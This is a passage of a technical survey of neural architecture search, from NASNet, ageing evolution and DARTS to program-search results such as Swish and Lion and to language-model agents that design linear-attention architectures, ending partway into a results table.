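Because searching directly on ImageNet would have taken far too much computation, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) used CIFAR-10 as a proxy in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. They searched only for a small module, or cell, and decided by hand how to stack copies of it into an ImageNet network, how many to use and how wide to make them.

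The search produced two cells, a normal cell that keeps the height and width of its input and a reduction cell that halves them. Each consists of five blocks. For every block, the controller picked two inputs, an operation for each input and a way to merge the results, making 50 choices across the two cells. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 available operations because they were common in the literature.

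Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, counted the designs in a similar space with fewer operations. Each of their cells has four nodes. Node k picks two of the k + 1 results available to it and applies one of seven operations to each, so the number of possible cells is

∏ₖ₌₁⁴ [(k + 1)k/2 × 7²] = (1 × 3 × 6 × 10) × 49⁴ ≈ 10⁹

There are about 10¹⁸ possible combinations of a normal cell and a reduction cell. This count includes some duplicates, because different diagrams can describe the same network.

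### Ageing evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the NASNet space, as the cell-based space came to be known, without a controller. Their method, ageing evolution, works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks with random cells.
2. Draw 25 networks at random from this population and take the most accurate one as the parent.
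3. Copy the parent's design and usually make one random change, either rerouting a connection or swapping an operation.
4. Train the new network for 25 passes through the data and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

The search stops after 20,000 networks and returns the most accurate one.

Evolutionary searches had often removed the worst network from the population. Training results vary by chance, so a network that scored well once by luck could stay in the population and produce many offspring. Ageing removes the oldest network instead, so a design lasts only if its copies also do well when trained from scratch.

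Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the same search space. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and reached similar accuracy, but evolution improved faster early on and its networks needed fewer operations.

### DARTS and the softmax relaxation

In reinforcement learning and evolution, each candidate gives the search one number, its accuracy. DARTS instead turns the choice of operation into continuous values that gradient descent can adjust. On each connection between two nodes, it runs all the candidate operations and takes a weighted average of their outputs:

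ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

The weights are a softmax of the scores α, with one score for each operation on each connection. There are eight candidates, including a "zero" operation that means no connection. All scores start at zero, so each candidate starts with a weight of 1/8.

The scores α now stand for the architecture, and the search looks for the α whose trained weights w\*(α) give the lowest validation loss. Finding w\*(α) exactly would mean training the whole network again after every small change to α. DARTS instead takes a single training step of size ξ from the current weights w, where L_train is the training loss:

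w\*(α) ≈ w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

The procedure alternates between updating α on the validation data and updating w on the training data. At the end, each node keeps its two strongest incoming connections, with the best-scoring operation on each. Liu and colleagues then discarded the weights and trained a larger network of these cells from scratch.

The separate validation data matter. When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and w in turn on all the data together, the resulting design had an error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS and 3.29% for the best of 24 random designs. They suspected that α had overfitted the training data. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still search only for a cell, to keep the problem manageable.

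### Weight sharing and the cost of a search

Much of DARTS's speed comes from weight sharing. The search trains one large network that contains every candidate, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) calls a weight-sharing or one-shot model. Candidates with the same operation in the same place use the same weights for that operation.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, used a simple version of weight sharing. For each batch of images, they picked a random design and updated only the weights it used. They then tested thousands of random designs with the finished weights, without further training. On CIFAR-10 this took about 0.8 minutes per design, compared with 19 minutes for training that stops early on weak designs and four hours for full training. Sharing weights saves time but ranks designs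 only roughly.

The table lists the compute used by each search in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. All the networks except Zoph and Le's were trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

| Method | Search strategy | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole networks | 22,400 | 3.65% |
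| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Ageing evolution, cells | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with weight sharing | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent with weight sharing | 4 | 2.76% |
| Li and Talwalkar | Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Li and Talwalkar | Random search with weight sharing | 2.7 | 2.85% |

These GPU-day figures are only roughly comparable, because the GPUs differed and some searches need repeated runs. Li and Talwalkar spent another 6 GPU-days choosing among their weight-sharing runs. Zoph and colleagues calculated the 22,400 figure by multiplying 800 GPUs by 28 days, which gives GPU-days, although they labelled it GPU-hours. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks for the same search, which would halve the figure. Even so, the GPU time needed for a search fell by a factor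 of thousands in less than two years.

### NASNet, AmoebaNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3

Four families of image classifiers account for most of the reputation of neural architecture search in this period.

| Network | What people fixed | What the search chose | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (2017) | Stacking, depth and width of the network; 13 operations | Wiring and operations of two cells | 82.7%, against 81.5% for the best published human design |
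| AmoebaNet-A (2018) | Stacking, depth and width of the network; 8 operations | Wiring and operations of two cells | 82.8% at NASNet-A's size, 83.9% when much larger |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | Type of block, overall layout, rule for scaling up | Filter sizes, widths and number of layers in each stage | 77.1%, against 76.0% for ResNet-50 with 11 times the operations |
| MobileNetV3-Large (2019) | Type of block, activation function, first and last layers | Filter sizes, widths and number of layers | 75.2%, against 72.0% for MobileNetV2 |

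**NASNet.** NASNet-A's lead in accuracy was short-lived. SENet, a human design that was unpublished when Zoph and colleagues wrote, also scored 82.7%, although NASNet-A needed only 56% as many operations per image. Among models for phones, Zoph and colleagues reported 74.0% accuracy for a small NASNet-A and 70.9% for the human-designed ShuffleNet. Liu and colleagues list ShuffleNet at 73.7%, which would cut the lead from 3.1 points to 0.3. Training also explains part of the CIFAR-10 result, since cutout alone lowered the small NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%.

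**AmoebaNet.** At equal size, AmoebaNet-A matched NASNet-A. Its record of 83.9% came from enlarging the network to 469 million parameters, which raised the computation per image about 4.5 times. Real and colleagues also found that the evolved cells fed unusually many branches into their output, and tests confirmed that this improved accuracy. ResNeXt, a human design, had already shown the same thing, so this was another rediscovery.

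**EfficientNet.** Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, took both the search space and the main building block from earlier work on networks for phones. The search maximised

ACC(m) × [FLOPS(m)/T]^(−0.07)

where ACC(m) is the accuracy of network m, FLOPS(m) is its number of operations per image and T is a target of 400 million. Doubling the operations lowers the second factor by about 5%, so a network with twice the operations has to reach about 81% to score as well as one with 77%.

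The search produced only the smallest member of the family, EfficientNet-B0. To make the larger ones, Tan and Le multiplied the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15 each time the computation roughly doubled. They found these constants with a small grid search. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3% accuracy, so the 7.2-point gain over B0 came from a scaling rule that people designed. The rule also improved ResNet and earlier MobileNets, which did not come from this search.

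**MobileNetV3.** Howard and colleagues at Google began with a network found by an earlier search that measured speed on a real phone. They used a second algorithm to trim individual layers until the network met a speed target. They also redesigned the slow first and last layers by hand and switched to an activation function that takes less compute. MobileNetV3 was 3.2 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 and took about a fifth less time per image. The search and the manual changes both contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

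EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are still in use. PyTorch's standard vision library, torchvision, includes trained versions of both, but not of NASNet or AmoebaNet.

### How much the search itself contributed

A search can succeed because its method selects good designs or because people gave it a search space full of them. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random designs on CIFAR-10, and an earlier comparison for ENAS used a single random design. Li and Talwalkar thought these baselines were too weak, so they gave random search the same search space as DARTS and about as much computation.

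In one version of random search, each design trained for a single pass through the data. The best quarter then trained for four times as long, and the process repeated. The search tried more than 700 designs, and the chosen one had an average error of 3.03% over ten training runs. Random search with weight sharing reached 2.85%, against 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, about 0.1 points. But 2.85% was the best result from six repetitions of the search, and the average was 2.92%, so DARTS may still have a small advantage.

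On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing had a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS had 55.7, but a repeat of the random search gave 56.5. A human-designed LSTM with a richer output layer had 54.4, better than all three. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with designs drawn at random, without even a random search to pick the best ones. For each method, they drew eight random designs from its own search space and trained them exactly as the method trained the designs it found. They then compared the average accuracy of the random designs with that of eight searched designs on five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over the random average was 0.69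 percentage points. The searched designs averaged below the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method beat the random average on all five datasets.

Three further experiments in the DARTS space help explain why. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs on CIFAR-10, and accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. The roughly 10¹⁸ designs in the space therefore vary very little in accuracy, at least on this task. When they replaced the menu of operations with a deliberately poor one, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so the human-designed overall layout probably mattered more than the operations. Changing the training recipe moved accuracy by over 3 points. With the best recipe, one of eight random designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

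These results don't show that search is useless, because Yang and colleagues tested only methods that needed less than four GPU-days, and searches that used more computation had done better against chance. Zoph and colleagues found that the best design from reinforcement learning was more than a percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, though they measured this after only 20 passes through the data.

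CIFAR-10 also leaves little room to improve. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for NAS-Bench-201, a space of 15,625 designs, small enough that its developers trained all of them. The best design scores 94.37% on CIFAR-10, 0.40 points above a ResNet. Random search averages 93.70%, ageing evolution 93.92% and the original DARTS 54.30%. DARTS does badly because it tends to fill its designs with connections that do no computation. On a harder task, a shrunken ImageNet with 120 classes, the best design scores 47.31% and the ResNet 43.63%. Improved versions of DARTS reached 46.34% on this task, compared with 44.57% for random search.

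#### Retrained ResNets

Better training also closed much of the gap between searched networks and older human designs. Bello and colleagues' retrained 200-layer ResNet came within 0.6 points of the accuracy of NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A at comparable sizes, and two small architectural changes took it past both. In *ResNet strikes back*, a 50-layer ResNet reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with the 76.0% Tan and Le had listed for the same design when they introduced EfficientNet.

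The comparison is not entirely fair to the searched networks, because NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A would presumably also gain from newer training. In 2022, researchers at Meta and Berkeley modernised the ResNet itself. Better training took their 50-layer ResNet from 76.1% to 78.8%, and manual design changes, many borrowed from vision Transformers, took it to about 82%. They called the result ConvNeXt. EfficientNet-B4 had scored 83.0% in 2019 with a similar number of operations, so people had closed most of the gap.

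### Efficiency on phones and chips

Defenders of architecture search reply that accuracy was never its only aim. Tan and Le argue that search produces phone-sized networks that are more efficient than hand-designed ones because it can tune the width, depth and filter sizes extensively. Choosing the width and filter size of every layer to suit one chip is tedious for a person, but a machine can measure how long each version takes to run. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes a search that jointly optimised accuracy and running time on mobile devices.

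The controls by Li and Talwalkar and by Yang and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about efficiency. Retraining a ResNet-50 raises its accuracy, but the network still needs 4.1 billion operations per image, compared with 0.39 billion for EfficientNet-B0.

But an efficiency gain holds only for the quantity and hardware that the search optimised. Tan and Le minimised the number of operations because they were not targeting a particular device, although that number predicts speed poorly. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, Bello and colleagues' ResNets ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy. After people noticed the problem, they added a type of block that ran faster on such chips to the search that produced Tan and Le's EfficientNetV2 (2021), which also took training speed into account.

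### Present use

The search for cells in image classifiers is largely finished, but the method is still useful for tasks that have no well-developed human design. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) compiles published results for seven classification tasks built to test search on unfamiliar data, such as predicting the result of a chess game from the board and identifying the writer of a text. A ResNet-18 had an average error of 26.2%. The best of six conventional search methods on each task averaged 15.0% and beat the ResNet on all seven. These figures overstate the advantage of search, because the best method for each task was chosen after the results were known, and a single task accounts for more than half of the difference.

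NAS-Bench-360 compares architecture search with specialised human designs on ten tasks from fields such as medicine and astronomy. A variant of DARTS beat a standard ResNet-type network on seven tasks, but beat the expert's design on only three. This suggests that search is a reasonable substitute when no expert is available, but usually does worse than an expert's design.

Researchers now also start the search from an existing human design. Ericsson and colleagues, cited by Jeong and colleagues, found that this helps. Their search used ageing evolution, began with the same standard ResNet-type network, and covered a much broader space than a menu of cells. It lowered the error on seven of the ten tasks, for example from 23.4% to 21.5% on CIFAR-100, but raised it on the other three, including a task of finding cosmic rays in telescope images, where the error tripled.

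Jeong and colleagues have a language model write a starting design and lay out the search space around it. They still search with ageing evolution by default, using a population of 16 that includes the starting design and slightly altered copies of it. Evolution improved on the language model's design in 15 of 17 tasks, though some of the gains were tiny.

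## Automated search over formulas and programs

Some searches combine mathematical operations instead of choosing among ready-made layers. Between 2017 and 2023, Google researchers used such searches to produce an activation function, a new version of the Transformer, several small learning algorithms and an optimizer. Another Google search in the same period chose among layers, but from a far larger space than earlier searches had used. Most of the results matched or closely resembled published work, and the few later used in leading models were changes to components.

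### Searching over operations

The simplest case is a search for a single formula. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) built candidate activation functions from units of the form b(u₁(x), u₂(x)), where u₁ and u₂ each change one number, for example by squaring it or taking its sine, and b combines the two results, for example by adding them. With 25 options each for u₁ and u₂ and 10 for b, one unit gives 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough to test them all. Chaining units gives up to about 10¹² formulas, and for these larger spaces they trained a controller like Zoph and Le's.

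*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched over whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a program with three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn updates the memory using the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every machine-learning concept.

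Two later searches each covered only part of the system. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched over programs that define one block of a language model, using basic functions such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these functions, but a program could build it from them. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen et al., 2023) searched over optimizers built from a set of 45 mathematical functions.

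*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search closer to the older ones. Its search space included ready-made attention and convolution layers, but it still contained about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible designs, because each design involved 156 choices of layer, activation, normalization, width and wiring.

Good candidates are rare in these freer spaces, so random search does much worse than among fixed layers. Real and colleagues found that about one program in 10⁷ was acceptable for linear regression, even after limiting the search to the operations the task needs. Chen and colleagues tried 2 million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer. In the Primer space, 78% of random programs of the same length as the Transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training.

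Three of the searches therefore started from a human design. The searches for the Evolved Transformer and Primer started from the Transformer, and the optimizer search started from AdamW. In trial runs for the Evolved Transformer, searches that started from the Transformer reached an average perplexity of 4.50 (lower is better), compared with 5.23 for searches that started from random designs. The Transformer itself scored 4.75.

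### One program, two mutations

A simplified version of AutoML-Zero's linear-regression task, with made-up numbers, shows how the procedure works. The program has to learn the rule y = 2x from four examples: (1, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 4) and (−2, −4). Suppose the population contains this program:

```
Setup:    r = 0.1
Predict:  p = w * x
Learn:    e = y - p
          d = r * e
          w = w + d
```

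All memory is initialized to zero, so w starts at 0. Positive and negative examples move w in opposite directions, and after all four examples it is only 0.10. For x = 3, the program outputs 0.30 instead of 6, an error of 5.70.

A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, rewrites one of the three parts at random, or changes one input or output of an instruction. Suppose a mutation inserts `d = d * x` before the last line. Then w rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.38, 1.03 and finally 1.42, and the error on the test example drops to 1.75. The program now performs gradient descent, the standard way to fit a line step by step.

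Suppose another mutation changes the last line of a copy of the improved program to `w = r + d`. The copy then overwrites its weight at every step instead of adjusting it, and its error is 4.25.

Both new programs join the population. The search uses ageing evolution, and each new parent is the best of ten programs drawn at random. The program with an error of 1.75 will often become a parent, while the one with an error of 4.25 will probably drop out of the population without descendants.

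AutoML-Zero tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, because the tasks were tiny and it reused the scores of programs that computed the same thing.

### Size, cost and outcome

| Result | Starting point | Candidates | Computation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish (2017) | No starting design | All formulas in small spaces, a sample in larger ones | 10,000 training steps of a 20-layer ResNet per formula | 0.9 points better than ReLU on ImageNet in a small NASNet-A |
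| Evolved Transformer (2019) | Transformer | 15,000 | About 1,360 TPU-days | BLEU of 29.8, against a previous record of 29.7 |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Empty programs | Roughly 10¹³ | 50,000 CPU-core-days | 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for a two-layer network |
| Primer (2021) | Transformer | 25,000 | About 1,150 TPU-days | Same loss as an older Transformer with 4.2 times less computation |
| Lion optimizer (2023) | AdamW | 200,000–300,000 per run, about a tenth of them trained | About 3,000 TPU-days | Up to 2 points better than AdamW on ImageNet |
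| Reinforcement learning rule (2025) | Random network | Continuous adjustment of one network | Hundreds of agents in parallel | Matched or beat leading human-designed rules on several benchmarks |

TPU-days refer to the second generation of Google's AI chips. Three entries are estimates based on published details. The Evolved Transformer search took 979 million training steps, and 300,000 steps took about 10 hours on one chip. The Primer search spent about 1.1 hours on each candidate. The AutoML-Zero figures are calculated assuming 10,000 cores running for five days at the speeds above.

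Cheaper search methods were sometimes competitive. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000. Its own gradient-based search cost about $1,250 per run, and the resulting design did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

### Rediscoveries

Swish is the function f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β can be fixed or trained. At β = 0, Swish equals x/2, and as β grows, it approaches ReLU, max(x, 0).

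Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that Swish with β = 1 is the same as the SiL, a function that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning. GELU, from 2016, also has nearly the same shape as Swish with β = 1.4. Swish was easier to find because the search's list of ways to combine two numbers included σ(x₁) · x₂, which gives Swish when x₁ = βx and x₂ = x.

The trainable β was the new part, and it added little on CIFAR-10. In a 164-layer ResNet, Swish reached 94.5% with a trained β and 94.7% with β fixed at 1, and the two versions tied in two other networks. Swish beat ReLU in all nine models in the paper's summary, and it beat GELU in eight and tied in one. The search therefore provided good evidence for an existing function that people had barely tested.

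In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues evolved programs on tasks whose training data came from small two-layer networks with random weights. With one task, the evolved program simply stored that network's weights. With as many as 100 tasks, storing the weights no longer worked, and the search rediscovered the two-layer network, along with code for backpropagation. But they had limited the operations to those a two-layer network needs and had set the length of each part of the program to match the known solution.

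Real and colleagues lifted these limits in a larger experiment on pairs of image classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one added noise to its input, multiplied two versions of the input together, rescaled its gradients and combined its weights from all training steps. They compared the last three features to published methods, including one from 2002.

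When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate using the average of the weights, and none of the 30 control runs did. Real and colleagues did not know why. This finding is harder to trace to earlier work than the others and might be a new idea, but they saw it only on very small problems.

### Recombinations and small edits

The Evolved Transformer added wide convolutions, gates, branches and Swish to the lower part of each block and left the upper part almost unchanged. The search space included convolutions and gates because recent human designs used them. The 2018 model QANet had already combined the same kind of convolution with attention.

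The Evolved Transformer's gains over the Transformer were consistent but small, and they shrank as the models grew. On English-to-German translation, it scored 0.7 BLEU points higher at 7 million parameters and 0.2 points higher at about 210 million. Tay and colleagues later found that it beat the Transformer on language-understanding tests at a smaller size but did worse at a larger one.

Primer has more to offer. So, Mańke and colleagues removed its changes one at a time and found that two accounted for most of the gain:

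- **Squared ReLU.** The feed-forward layer uses max(x, 0)² instead of max(x, 0).
- **Short convolutions in attention.** After computing the queries, keys and values, the model mixes each with those of the two preceding tokens.

The other changes mattered less or did not generalise. A wider feed-forward layer helped mostly in small models, and multiplying some values by −1.12 had no effect.

Both main changes had precedents, since researchers had studied powers of ReLU as activation functions in 2016 and several Transformers already contained convolutions. But So and colleagues believed they were the first to show that squared ReLU helps in Transformers and to put convolutions at that point in the attention layer.

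The 4.2-fold saving is also much smaller against a better baseline. It was measured against the original design of T5, a Google language model, at about 537 million parameters. A version of T5 with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, both designed by people, reached the same loss in 4,600 TPU-hours, compared with 3,800 for Primer and 15,700 for the original. Primer was therefore only about 1.2 times as efficient as the improved version. At a lower loss the ratio was 2, but So and colleagues warn that such ratios grow when the baseline trains for longer than it needs to.

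### A new optimizer

Lion is the best case for a new formula from program search. The raw result, after the removal of redundant lines, was a 12-line program that included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and an averaging constant above 1. Chen and colleagues simplified it to three steps:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

w ← w − η(u + λw)

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is a weight, η is the learning rate, and λ controls how much the weights shrink at each step. Because of the sign function, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the shrinking.

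People did much of the simplification. Three lines of the program squared m, took the square root and divided m by the result, which leaves only the sign of m. Two other lines averaged the gradient with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Substituting one into the other gives a single average with a constant of 0.899 × 1.109 ≈ 0.997, but Chen and colleagues use 0.99. They deleted the arcsine because the optimizer worked just as well without it.

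Like Lion, signSGD, a human design from 2018, uses only the sign, and one version keeps a running average. Lion differs by using one constant to update the average and another to mix in the current gradient. Earlier optimizer searches could not have found this, because people had fixed in advance how the average worked. Other runs of the search that found Lion produced programs resembling AdaGrad and AdaBelief, two existing optimizers.

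To check that the search itself mattered, Chen and colleagues also tuned the constants of AdamW with four times as much computation, which gave a significantly worse result than evolution. They then tested promising programs on tasks 10 and 100 times larger, because many runs produced optimizers that worked only on the small tasks.

Lion raised the accuracy of a medium-sized Vision Transformer on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and it needs less memory than AdamW. Google uses it to train a model for search advertising. The results for language models were weaker. Lion halved the computation needed to train a 731-million-parameter model on books, but for models with up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a much larger dataset, its loss was no better than that of the standard optimizer Adafactor. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still treats as an open question whether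 optimizers found on small tasks work at full scale.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, such as a program that plays a game. An update rule specifies how the agent should change after each experience. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported DiscoRL, an update rule that a machine had learned. The rule is a neural network rather than a formula.

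The network starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless at first. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn by following them. The system measures how well the agents do, works out which small change to the network would have improved their results, and makes that change. The agents also produce extra predictions with no preset meaning, which the network gradually comes to use.

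The researchers trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and tested it without further adjustment on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version, trained on all three collections, was stronger. Both also worked on games outside their training, such as NetHack. The rule beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks.

Parts of the rule seem to be new. Its extra predictions picked up upcoming events such as large rewards, and how varied the agent's future choices would be. DeepMind's *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a milder version of this. The earlier rule developed its own form of bootstrapping, which means learning partly from one's own predictions. It was trained only on toy problems but could still play Atari games to some extent.

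### What survives in current models

SwiGLU is the most widespread descendant of these searches, but most of it came from people. It computes

(Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. The multiplication by xV is a gate, which people had introduced for language models in 2017. Noam Shazeer combined it with Swish and other activation functions in 2020. Search contributed only the case for Swish, in a form that already existed.

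The gate probably matters more than Swish, because only gated activation functions beat the baseline on every measure in the 2021 retest by Narang and colleagues. A 2026 model with SwiGLU would probably look much the same if nobody had run the search for activation functions.

Squared ReLU owes more to search, because its use in Transformers goes back to Primer, although the function itself is older. Nvidia adopted it in its Nemotron-4 language model in 2024 and kept it in the Nemotron-H hybrids, and entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun also use it. It is much less common than SwiGLU but closely related to it. If the gate in SwiGLU uses ReLU instead of Swish, and its two weight matrices W and V are equal, the product is exactly squared ReLU.

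### How large the discoveries were

These searches have mostly improved individual components. None produced a replacement that became the default, or a major innovation. The convolutions in Primer and the branches in the Evolved Transformer change how information moves through the network, so they could have counted as major innovations, but most leading models never adopted them.

The starting points may explain much of this. A search that begins with the Transformer and keeps small improvements will tend to stay near the Transformer. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and moved much further from its starting point, but it arrived at techniques people had already discovered. It also had to use such small tasks that it could not have shown the value of an idea that helps only at scale.

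DiscoRL is the best example of an automated search going beyond small edits to human designs. The search began with a random network and produced a complete learning rule that outperformed rules experts had refined for years. If a similar search worked for architectures, past results would be a poor guide to what automated search can find. However, DiscoRL is only indirect evidence about architectures because it is a rule for training agents. People also designed the procedure that improved the rule and decided that agents should make extra predictions.

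## Architecture design by language-model agents

Since 2025, language-model agents have written and trained thousands of new architectures. The best have beaten human designs of similar size, but by small margins. The agents' developers ran most of these tests, using models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The new designs mainly combine human-made parts in new ways. No outside group appears to have reproduced the results, and no leading model is known to use one of the designs.

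### How the agents work

Most of these systems share a loop. ASI-ARCH, which searched for linear-attention layers, repeats five steps:

1. A language model proposes a design. It sees one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and three notes from a library that summarises about 100 research papers.
2. The same model writes the code. Other model calls check that the idea differs from the system's earlier proposals and that the code has no obvious faults.
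3. The system trains a network of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent repairs the code.
4. Another model compares the result with those of related designs and records which change probably helped.
5. The design, its score and the analysis go into a shared memory, from which the next proposal draws.

The score has three equal parts:

score = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

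The two Δ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention architecture that corrects old entries in its memory instead of only adding new ones. The function σ maps each improvement to the range from 0 to 1. J, which makes up a third of the score, is a language model's subjective grade for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

Because the agent writes code instead of choosing from a list, it could in principle produce an operation that nobody had thought to include. People still set limits on the search. According to *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes the same search, the computation in each new layer had to grow more slowly than the square of the text length. ASI-ARCH also stopped any run that trained at less than half of DeltaNet's speed.

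One of ASI-ARCH's safeguards could also reject a breakthrough. The system discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a low loss usually means the network has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. But the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models imply that a modern Transformer's loss is roughly 11% to 17% below an LSTM's at the same computation, depending on the value of the loss floor. With an LSTM as the baseline, this filter might have discarded the Transformer. ASI-ARCH also tests directly whether a network uses later tokens, by altering them and checking that its earlier outputs stay the same, but it runs this test only on designs that reach the next stage.

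### Designs for language models

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presented a system called Genesys. Its agents start from known designs, break the code of each into units, and change one unit at a time. They can consult a library of 297 papers that people selected. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and fully tested 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. The best designs beat comparable Transformer and Mamba-2 models on six of nine common benchmarks. Because they were picked from more than a thousand, this result makes them competitive with the human designs but not clearly better. Changing one unit at a time also raised the share of attempts that produced a valid design by about 86 percentage points, so writing code that ran seems to have been a major obstacle.

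ASI-ARCH worked at a larger scale, with 1,773 small networks, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both the measurements and the language model's grade. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them state of the art. That label overstates the result, because it means only that these designs beat DeltaNet in this one test.

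Xu and colleagues then trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 51.04% for DeltaNet, 51.38% for the human-made Mamba-2 and 52.01% for the best agent design. From these scores they claim nearly three times Mamba-2's gain over DeltaNet, but both gains are under one percentage point. One of the five designs scored below Mamba-2.

The five designs also needed 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18% to 32% more slowly. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the new designs probably used more computation to get their extra accuracy. Their lead might shrink or disappear in a comparison at equal computation.

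The system also summarised the common features of its best designs as rules and applied them to three other human-made designs at 340 million parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, the closest relative of DeltaNet, but only by 0.35 for Mamba-2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. The improved GLA still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba-2.

#### Arranging blocks and writing new ones

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents two jobs with different amounts of freedom. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange basic building blocks into whole networks. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and the best designs were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures, some Transformer variants and the others hybrids of Transformer and Mamba layers. One Transformer variant improved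 accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, a Transformer that Meta released in 2024, and one hybrid improved it by 3.8%.

One of the agents' hybrids scaled 23% more efficiently than Nvidia's Nemotron-2. This comparison is more informative than the one with Llama 3.2, because Nemotron-2 is itself a hybrid, while Llama 3.2 is easy for a hybrid to beat in 2026.

In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long inputs. Their designs fell slightly short of the best human design, coming within 2.3% on document matching and 2.6% on text classification. The agents beat their human-made baselines when they arranged existing blocks, but the two tasks used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

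#### A team of 16 agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest system, a team of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each copy received a briefing of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or cache management. The team had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026, at 150 million parameters. The agents could change only the recurrent part of the network; its depth, width and feed-forward layers were fixed. They trained 63 candidates, each with the same total computation.

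The best candidate is Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). To the matrix memory S of Gated DeltaNet-2, CFDN adds a vector c that contributes the same information to every query. In simplified form, its prediction for the value that belongs to a key k is

v̂ = c + Sk

When the actual value differs from v̂, CFDN first adjusts c to absorb part of the error, then adjusts S to fit the rest. Information that many tokens share tends to go into the vector c, so the matrix S can store what is specific to each key.

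Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters, again with matched computation:

| Design | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Common-sense accuracy | Synthetic retrieval | Real-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
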